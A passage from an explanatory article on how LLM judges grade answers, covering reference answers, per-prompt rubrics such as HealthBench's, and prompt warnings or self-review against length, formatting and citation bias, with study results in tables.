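| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
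| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

References that the judges wrote themselves helped on questions the judges could answer, but not on questions they couldn't, where human references made the largest difference. A good reference could also make up for a weaker judge. In pointwise grading, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without any.

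These figures probably overstate the benefit of human references. The annotators saw the same references as the judges and were told to treat them as correct when grading, so part of the agreement may come from sharing those references.

A reference's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, a difference within the margin of error. With no reference, average kappa was 0.46. An evaluator can therefore have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them.

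### Evidence in place of an answer

Newer judges also grade more accurately when they have the source document. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but its extra capability did not make up for the missing document.

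The judge doesn't need the whole source. In a test on answers to questions about retrieved passages, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. But the source has to match the question. Giving the judge a document from another question raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9, while the correct source lowered them to 7.5.

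Evidence can also be incomplete, and a judge may then flag a claim for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore grades the judge's stated reason as well as the flag.

### When several answers are right

A single reference works best when a question has one right answer. Suppose the question is how a small shop can cut its heating bill, and the reference is "insulate the roof". The table gives three answers with invented scores out of 10.

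| Answer | Quality | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Insulate the roof | 8 | 10 |
| Fit a timer so that the heating goes off at night | 8 | 2 |
| Insulate the roof, then leave the heating on all night | 3 | 7 |

If the judge gives similarity a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, the timer scores 8 − 6w and the bad advice in the last row scores 3 + 4w, so the bad advice scores higher when w exceeds one half. The judge may be comparing the texts accurately, but it is measuring similarity instead of quality.

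Kumar and colleagues found this problem when a judge had to identify sentences with errors in news summaries. They varied whether the judge saw the article, a correct human-written summary, or both.

| The judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

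The judge did much worse when it was given a correct reference summary along with the article. Any summary leaves out some facts, and the judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even when the article supported them. Comparing two short summaries may also be easier than searching an article, though the experiment did not test that explanation. The result comes from one judge and one dataset.

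On questions with a single correct answer, the same team found the opposite. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither a reference nor background evidence, 0.852 with the evidence and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more false answers with the reference (88.2%) than with the evidence (85.0%).

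An evaluator can supply several acceptable answers or state which parts of the reference are essential, but neither is practical when good answers vary widely. Even a tool call can have more than one correct value, and *Judges Follow the Reference* warns that a reference naming one can make a judge reject another.

### When the reference is wrong

MT-Bench originally used references generated by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct calculation is

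½ × |0(1 − 3) + (−1)(3 − 0) + 3(0 − 1)| = ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3

The reference has a sign error, which changes the last step to ½ × |3 − 3| = 0. A judge that follows it will fail every model that answers 3 and pass any model that makes the same mistake. Repeating the judgment or swapping the order of the answers doesn't help, because the reference stays the same.

Judges follow wrong references even on questions they can answer. Krumdick and colleagues introduced mistakes into correct references while keeping their style. On questions the judges had answered correctly themselves, average kappa fell from 0.56 with no reference to 0.22 with a wrong one. A reference taken from an unrelated question lowered kappa less, to 0.47. GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. In one case it identified that the reference had mixed up two financial products, and it correctly accepted the answer.

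Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied the opposite failure, in which a judge ignores the reference. They replaced the references for short factual questions with false answers that conflicted with the judges' knowledge, then measured how often each judge graded according to the reference it was given. On science questions, with false answers taken at random from other questions, GPT-4o's rate fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. When the false answers were plausible, GPT-5 followed them in at least 98% of its verdicts on all four datasets.

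A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but prompting it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges still have the problem, but their results suggest it is much smaller in newer reasoning models. Qwen3-30B graded according to the false science references 49.3% of the time without reasoning and 85.2% with reasoning.

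Following the reference is useful when the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example if a sports title has changed hands since its training. But it also makes the judge more vulnerable to mistakes in the reference. In the opening example, the judge was 83% accurate without references and 95% accurate with correct ones. Suppose 70% of the answers are right, and a wrong reference makes the judge fail every answer, so that it is correct only 30% of the time. If a share e of the references are wrong, its accuracy is

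95% − 65% × e

This falls below 83% when more than about 18% of the references are wrong. Model-written references are also most likely to be wrong on hard questions, where the judge most needs help.

### Biases that a reference leaves

A reference mainly makes the judge less likely to accept a confident wrong answer, as in the mathematics test. A human-written reference can also reduce self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges marked their own wrong answers correct more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap was particularly large when judges had no reference or used one they had written, and human-written references narrowed it. A judge's own reference is likely to share the mistakes in its answers, so even a verified set of references written by one model is worth checking for this bias.

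A reference is less likely to remove verbosity or style bias. If two answers both match it, the judge can't use it to choose between them, and bullet points or extra length can still decide the verdict. Krumdick and colleagues' pairs can't be used to measure this, because each contains one correct and one incorrect answer. The researchers still judged every pair in both orders to control for position bias.

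A reference can even make a judge stricter than people about how detailed an answer should be. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared human raters with a judge that had official answers to legal questions. The judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted but passed only 3% of those they rejected, so it put the answering model's accuracy at 62%, while people put it at 72%. Some of the answers it wrongly failed were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

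Evaluators can check for some of these errors with control answers. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, has its judges grade three controls for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The solution to a different case has the style of a good legal answer but the wrong content, so a high score for it would suggest style bias.

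### The cost of references

Showing a reference to the judge only adds some text to each prompt, but writing one can take a lot of work. In the finance study, each question and its reference took about an hour to create, clean and verify, or roughly 160 hours for the whole set. The evaluator can reuse the references for every model tested. Training a model may require references for far more prompts, and at the same rate 10,000 of them would take about five years of full-time work. References that depend on changing facts also need regular updates.

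Some prompts have no useful reference answer. An unsolved research problem has no known answer. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, one of the MT-Bench questions, has many good answers, so similarity to one of them doesn't indicate quality. An evaluator can still list what a good post should contain, such as cultural experiences and places to visit.

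## Rubrics and checklists written for each prompt

A list of what a good answer should contain is a rubric, although people also use the word for looser instructions.

Suppose a parent asks, "My three-year-old has had a fever of 39 °C since this morning. Can I give her half an aspirin?" With a general scoring guide, the judge might rate the answer's accuracy and helpfulness from 1 to 5. The same guide can be used for any question, but the judge has to work out what accuracy requires here. A described score scale also defines each score, for example that a 3 is mostly correct but lacks an important warning. An instance-specific rubric lists requirements for this question, such as telling the parent not to give aspirin, which can cause a rare but serious illness in children.

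An instance-specific rubric can have graded levels too, as in BiGGen, one of the test sets in *RubriX* (2026), but more often it is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues call such criteria "atomic" in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

The main argument for checklists is that they give the judge narrower questions. A judge asked whether an answer is good must decide what matters, check for it and weigh the results, and bias can enter at any of these steps. With a checklist, the judge only has to check whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is also easier to audit, because anyone can see which criteria an answer failed and dispute the verdict on any one of them.

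### Scoring one medical answer

The rubric and answer below are invented. The weights use the scale from *PRBench* (2025), in which legal and financial experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole number from −10 to 10. Positive weights mark things a good answer should do, and negative weights mark things it should avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent not to give aspirin | +10 | Yes |
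| Suggests paracetamol or ibuprofen and bases the dose on the child's weight | +6 | No, it suggests paracetamol but gives no dose |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −6 | No |
| Recommends a cold bath | −4 | Yes |

One way to turn these verdicts into a score between 0 and 1 is

score = (satisfied positive weight + avoided negative weight) / total absolute weight

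The answer meets positively weighted criteria worth 10 + 4 = 14 points and avoids negatively weighted ones worth 6 points. The absolute weights add up to 30, so the score is (14 + 6)/30 = 0.67.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, uses a different formula. It adds the weights of all criteria that are true of the answer, including negative ones, divides by the total positive weight, and raises any result below 0 to 0. This gives (14 − 4)/20 = 0.50. Both formulas rank answers to the same question identically, except among answers that the second one raises to 0. But an empty answer scores 0.33 with the first formula, because it avoids every mistake, and 0 with the second. When an evaluator averages over many questions, the first formula therefore gives more credit for saying little, especially where the rubric has many negative criteria.

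Two details of this rubric can easily cause errors. One is that the dosing criterion has two parts, and the answer meets only one. Under the grading prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge marks such a criterion true only if every part is met, so the answer gets no points for suggesting paracetamol. Splitting the criterion into two worth 3 points each would raise the score to 23/30 = 0.77. The guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) recommend splitting most criteria that contain "and".

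A judge can also misread negative criteria by treating "true" as praise. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* states that "true" means the bad behaviour is present. A judge that misread the cold-bath criterion would remove the penalty and raise the score from 0.67 to 0.80.

### HealthBench and agreement with physicians

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics of this kind to grade answers in 5,000 medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer meets the criteria for its conversation.

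Physicians also graded a sample of answers so that researchers could check the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these judgments and reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of the physicians' verdicts that the judge matched. Macro F1 averages the two scores. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

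A score of 0.709 is far from perfect, but the physicians also disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. HealthBench concluded that the judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. On 52 of the English conversations, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found that its judges agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728).

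This check covers only 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations. It does not directly measure how well the judge applies the thousands of criteria written for individual conversations. Those may be easier to check because they are more concrete, or harder because they require more specialised knowledge.

Rewriting the criteria would probably not remove much of the physicians' disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect.

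### One call per criterion or one for all

A judge can check each criterion in a separate call or return all its verdicts in one call. Separate calls guard against the halo effect, in which the judge's impression from one criterion influences its verdicts on the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main runs for this reason.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on InfoBench, where experts had answered yes-or-no questions about whether models followed instructions. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the experts was 0.464 when it judged each question separately and 0.167 when it judged them all in a single call. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.445 and 0.166. In the single call, the judges leaned heavily toward "yes".

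The difference was smaller and less consistent when the judges scored traits of student essays. On one set of essays, GPT-4o judged content slightly better in a single call, with a correlation of 0.696 compared with 0.673. InfoBench's long lists of specific questions may be harder to answer together than a few broad traits are to score together, but the experiment did not test this.

Grading each criterion in a separate call costs more. Grading one model on HealthBench takes 48,562 calls this way, compared with 5,000 if each call grades all the criteria for a conversation. *RubricEval* (2026) also found separate calls more accurate, but slower and more expensive.

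*FinResearchBench II* (2026) put about a hundred criteria in one prompt, and the judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on 91% of them. This consistency does not show that grading all the criteria in a single call is good enough, because a halo effect could recur in every run.

### Graded criteria, worked examples and the choice of judge

Rao and Callison-Burch compared yes-or-no and graded criteria on CHARM-100, a set of 100 artificial chatbot conversations. Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the reference level exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, but came within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

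These figures don't show that yes-or-no criteria are more reliable in general, because two options are easier to match by chance than five, and judging factual accuracy is a different task from judging naturalness. Graded criteria can preserve differences that a yes-or-no criterion loses, but they bring back the position bias among score options that Xu and colleagues studied. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that renumbering the levels can change the scores even when the descriptions of the levels stay the same.

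Rao and Callison-Burch also used 80 of the conversations to test two common additions, shuffling the order of the options and showing the judge three graded examples. The table gives the share of verdicts that exactly matched the reference label.

| Judge | Both additions | Without shuffling | Without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.4% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 51.0% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
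| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.4% | 24.0% | 21.5% |

The choice of judge made a much larger difference than either addition. Each configuration ran only once, so some of the smaller differences could be noise.

Examples may help more when they closely resemble the answers being graded. Five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at grading student answers to chemistry questions from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. Huynh and colleagues gave judges three graded essays on the same topic along with extra context. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores for word choice rose from 0.452 to 0.554, but Llama's fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

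A detailed rubric doesn't remove a judge's leniency. In another of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three research agents on 931 yes-or-no criteria. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Claude gave OpenAI's agent an average of 0.620 and Gemini gave it 0.771. Because each judge gave a verdict on every criterion, the researchers could see that the two disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items.

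### Computing the verdict or letting the judge decide

Once the judge has checked the criteria, the evaluator can compute the score with a formula or ask the judge for an overall verdict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an overall verdict can go wrong. In one case, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in directly. The judge noted that answer B failed this requirement but chose B anyway because it explained the problem better.

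A formula prevents the judge from ignoring its own findings, but it can let minor strengths make up for a serious failure. An answer to the fever question that approves the aspirin but gets everything else right loses 10 points and scores 20/30 = 0.67, the same as the answer in the table, which correctly warned against aspirin. The evaluator can avoid this by making some criteria mandatory, so that an answer that misses one fails regardless of its total.

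People don't simply count criteria when they judge an output overall. The InfoBench experts also gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, and those scores had a rank correlation of only 0.534 with the share of criteria met. A score computed from criteria can therefore be consistent and easy to audit but still differ from a person's overall judgment.

### Who writes the rubric

Human experts wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, but having a model write rubrics is much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy judges lose when they use model-written rubrics. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, choosing difficult prompts, answers with flawed reasoning, and pairs in which the worse answer looked better. Experts then wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. The table shows how often judges picked the preferred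 answer.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges' own rubrics helped, but human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, so the judges were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them.

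The generated rubrics often left out important requirements. Rubrics from five methods included only 26% to 54% of the human experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the experts'. An unmatched criterion may still be valid, because the experts listed only essential requirements, but it can dilute the score.

One prompt asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into one for the MongoDB database. The human rubric required the answer to admit that covering all cases was unrealistic. The generated rubric was written as if full coverage were possible, and it required specific libraries the user had not requested. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that honestly covered only some.

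Generating more rubrics did not solve this problem. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four generated rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own rubric but 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria. When people can't write complete rubrics, a few essential criteria from an expert may therefore be more useful than a long generated list.

### Testing generated criteria before using them

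Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, improve generated rubrics without human labels. Their method starts with an empty rubric and proposes one change at a time, usually a new criterion. Each proposed criterion has to pass two tests:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the current rubric and the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it fails only the new one. A judge must prefer the original.
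2. A model writes the best answer it can that meets the current rubric but fails the new criterion, then edits it to meet that criterion too. A judge must prefer the edited version.

The second test catches unnecessary criteria. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. Removing those steps leaves an answer with no explanation, so the criterion passes the first test. But an answer could explain in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step doesn't improve that answer, so the criterion fails the second test.

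Unnecessary criteria can change which answer wins. If a rubric for a question about the capital of Australia has three equally weighted criteria, one for correctness and two for style, a well-presented wrong answer scores 2/3 and a plain "Canberra" scores 1/3.

Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write rubrics and GPT-4.1 mini to apply them to pairs of answers from nine test sets. Average accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 71.1% for rubrics written in one step and 76.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 77.3% without the first test and 76.1% without the second. It was 74.3% when the judge compared the rubrics' text instead of answers written to satisfy them.

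Comparing answers also exposed bad criteria that looked reasonable. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It chose the original rubric 40% of the time when judging by the rubric text alone and 91% of the time when judging by the answers.

The method takes up to ten rounds for each prompt, and its costs kept rising after accuracy had mostly levelled off. It also depends on the judge that compares the answers. If that judge favours longer answers, a criterion that only makes answers longer could pass both tests.

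### Whether rubrics reduce length and style bias

*RubricBench* comes closest to a direct test. In many of its pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has more elaborate formatting or sounds more confident. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer only about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that some feature of the worse answers biased their choices. Rubrics written by humans raised their accuracy to 73% and 85%, respectively.

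This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing length or style bias, because the pairs also include complex instructions and faulty reasoning, and the published results don't separate them. A cleaner test would measure signed bias with and without a rubric on equally good answers.

Some length bias will probably remain, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy positive criteria, and extra text lowers the score only if it triggers a negative one. Adding a criterion about length may not be enough. When Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of answers in CHARM-100, it recognised 70% of those labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long.

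A judge may also pay too little attention to a criterion's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with Zheng and colleagues' study, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did not for 83% of the answers written by Gemma and 68% of those written by Llama. When this happens, the judge's general impression of an answer, including its style, can still determine the score.

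Clearer wording can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found the criteria on which five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On news summaries, this raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several graders, by 0.069. Rewriting the same number of less disputed criteria produced little of this gain. But the judges' rank correlation with experts changed by −0.007, well within the margin of error.

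Rewriting the rubrics did not clearly improve either kind of agreement on HealthBench or on a set of chatbot conversations. An evaluator who revises a rubric therefore needs some human labels to know whether the revision helped.

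## Telling the judge to ignore length and style

A rubric tells the judge what to look for. An evaluator can also tell it what to disregard, which may cost no more than a few extra sentences in the prompt. There are four versions of this idea:

- A general instruction asks the judge to be objective or to avoid bias.
- A warning names one bias and describes it, for example by stating that a longer answer isn't necessarily a better one.
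- In a self-review, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for bias and then decides again.
- Reformatting removes the cue before the judge sees it, for example by stripping headings and bullet points from both answers.

Instructions, warnings and self-reviews leave length and style cues in place, so they depend on the judge's ability to discount them. Reformatting removes the cues, but it can also remove useful content.

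### What the MT-Bench prompt already asked for

In their 2023 pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge not to let the order or length of the answers influence it, and not to favour certain names. They therefore measured the position bias that remained despite these instructions. On pairs of similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65.0% of the time, compared with 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude-v1.

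Claude-v1 did not follow the instruction about names either. Renaming the two assistants cut the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer from 75.0% to 11.2%, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A".

The prompt also included an instruction to consider the answers' "level of detail", which can conflict with the instruction about length. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose an answer that stated the same two points twice, and its stated reason was that the answer was more detailed.

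These results don't show that the instructions had no effect, because the team never ran the prompt without them. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues did compare prompts with and without an instruction about the order of score options, and the instruction barely helped. Worked examples may help more. Adding three to the MT-Bench prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, although the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive.

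MT-Bench's prompt for scoring single answers includes a request for detail but doesn't mention length. A developer who reuses it to produce rewards would need to add a warning about length.

### Warnings compared with self-review

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings with self-reviews for seven biases, using 500 test items for each. The standard prompt already told the judge to avoid bias and be objective, so the comparison measures what warnings and self-reviews add to a general instruction.

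To test three of the biases, the researchers had a model rewrite right and wrong answers without changing their claims. In the authority test, the wrong answer cites invented studies. In the confidence test, the wrong answer sounds certain and the right one hesitant. In the formatting test, a wrong mathematical solution has typeset equations and step headings, while the right one is plain text. The researchers also tried to sway the judge with claims about what most people prefer in the bandwagon test, and with positive wording in the sentiment test.

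Each cell gives percentages for the standard prompt, the warning and the self-review, in that order. The position row shows consistency when the answers swap positions, and the other rows show accuracy.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |
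| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |

Warnings changed each judge's accuracy on the verbosity and formatting tests by at most 1.2 points, which could be noise. Self-review raised every judge's accuracy on both tests. It helped Gemma most, adding 15.2 points on the verbosity test.

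With invented citations, by contrast, warnings worked better than self-review for all three judges. Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 cases with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them and self-review only 28. In one case, the question asked what link Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude chose the answer that described a link with vaccination. When reviewing its choice, Claude identified the paper as fraudulent but attributed the choice to the answer's relevance, not its apparent authority. The review prompt may have encouraged this by limiting reports of bias to cases with clear evidence.

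Self-review improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Yin and colleagues also describe the gains from warnings as consistent, but warnings improved only 13 combinations and made seven worse. The position warning described only a preference for the first answer, so it could push a judge that favours the second answer further towards it. The published results don't show which position each judge preferred.

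Self-review takes three calls per comparison, one each for the verdict, the critique and the new decision. It also works less well if the evaluator doesn't know which bias to name. On the verbosity test, Claude's accuracy rose from 94.0% to only 94.8% when it looked for "any systematic bias", but to 97.8% when the prompt described all seven biases without saying which one applied.

A separate model can also write the critique. In 2025, another team trained one, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, on examples of position, verbosity, bandwagon and sentiment bias. With its critiques, the three judges scored 97.8%, 97.2% and 89.4% on the verbosity test, about as well as with self-review. But position consistency fell for all three judges, even though the detector was trained on position bias. Gemma's fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. On authority, confidence and formatting biases, which were not in its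 training, the detector made results worse in five of nine cases. Retraining it on those biases would probably help.

### How a warning can hide real differences

The judges in this comparison had to choose one answer, so the experiment could not show whether a warning makes them declare too many ties. Suppose a judge adds 1 point to any answer with citations and declares a tie whenever one answer seems to lead by less than 0.5 points. A mild warning removes the extra point. A strict warning also makes the judge discount the supporting explanation, so a lead based on better support counts for only a fifth of its real size.

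| The answer without citations is | Real lead | No warning | Mild warning | Strict warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0 | −1, loses | 0, tie | 0, tie |
| Better supported | 2 | 1, wins | 2, wins | 0.4, tie |
| Right, while the other is wrong | 6 | 5, wins | 6, wins | 6, wins |

The strict warning has made the judge less able to detect small differences in quality. A test that uses only pairs of equally good answers and pairs with a wrong answer would miss this, because the judge gives the correct verdict on those pairs under either warning.

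Zhao and colleagues tested for this loss with five prompts, which ranged from no warning to an instruction to declare ties. They wrote 100 pairs of answers to HotpotQA questions. Both answers in each pair reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step. One question asks where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers name Coahuila in Mexico, but only the one without citations gives the evidence that connects the people living there to the Black Seminoles. Two annotators both preferred the answer without citations in 91 of the 100 pairs.

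The table shows how often each judge chose the better-supported plain answer. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Don't prefer an answer merely because it looks sourced | 100% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add necessary information | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
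| Judge correctness first, then support, but not presentation | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Declare a tie if the final answers are equally correct | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The collapse in the last row is unsurprising because that prompt told the judge to ignore differences in support. The fourth prompt explicitly allowed the judge to use the completeness of the support as a tiebreaker, yet Claude still declared ties in 28.5% of its verdicts. These ties had little to do with how close the answers were. Annotators had also seen a tie in only 12% of the pairs on which Claude declared one, barely more than the 9% in the whole set.

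The mildest warning was enough to stop the judges favouring citations in another 100 pairs, where the two answers were nearly equal but the one with citations was slightly vaguer. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 50.5% of the time, DeepSeek 24.5% and Claude 10.0%. With the mildest warning, all three rates fell to 0%. Most of the verdicts that had favoured citations became ties, which seems right, because both annotators preferred the plain answer in only one of these pairs.

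The size of the loss varied with the task. On 50 pairs from FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from financial data, Claude chose the better answer 94% of the time with the fourth prompt, but DeepSeek did so only 46% of the time. A prompt that worked for one judge or task therefore may not be safe for another.

### Where the studies disagree

Yin and colleagues recommend warnings as an easy improvement, while Zhao and colleagues show that they can make judges less accurate. Much of this difference comes from the test pairs. In Yin and colleagues' authority, confidence and formatting tests, one answer is always wrong. Zhao and colleagues also found that judges were at least 93% accurate on such pairs in the settings they report. In their tests, warnings lowered accuracy on pairs where both answers were correct but one was better supported.

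The studies also differ on how well a warning reduces judges' bias towards citations. In one study, the warning eliminated the preference for the vaguer answer, but in the other, Gemma still chose the wrong answer 25% of the time after the warning. The judges in the first study could declare a tie, which gave them an easy way to stop favouring citations. The citations in the second study supported false claims, so a judge that didn't know the facts had little other basis for choosing.

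The evidence on length conflicts more sharply. Zhao and colleagues found that their three judges already chose the original answer over a version padded with meaningless text 92% to nearly 100% of the time. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred the longer answer. The two studies used different judges, and Soumik's longer answers elaborated on the original instead of adding empty text. Telling a judge not to favor long answers makes little sense if it already marks them down.

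### Removing the cue from the answers

Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to remove citations without discarding the support behind them. In a first call, the judge converts both answers into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts, the links between them and any missing support. In a second call, it sees only the records and compares them.

With this method, the three judges chose the better-supported answer 97% to 100% of the time and declared a tie on every pair with identical content. An earlier version, which kept only what mattered for correctness, removed the citations but could lose the differences in support. The later version's success partly follows from its design, because a judge that writes "missing support" in a record has already done some of the grading.

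The method costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call and isn't completely reliable. In 400 comparisons between two systems whose full answers differed mainly in their citations, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 371 times without a warning and never after conversion. But DeepSeek chose it 4 times without a warning and 23 times after conversion.

Simpler methods work for formatting and length. A short program can strip markdown from every answer with very little compute. For length, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes AdapAlpaca, a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so the judge has little difference in length to reward.

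Soumik recommends removing formatting differences or telling the judge to disregard them, but tested neither. The results suggest caution, because two judges preferred markdown much more strongly on mathematical questions than on creative writing. On the scale from −1 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference was 1.00 on mathematical questions and 0.25 on creative writing, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 1.00 and 0. Headings and lists may make a calculation easier to follow, so removing them could remove a real advantage. If readers will see the formatting, an evaluator could score it separately.

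### Test pairs that reveal overcorrection

A judge overcorrects when it marks down length or formatting that carries useful content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes this problem in reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers. Several newer reward models penalise long answers, and trying to remove a preference for length can make a model score short wrong answers above correct ones.

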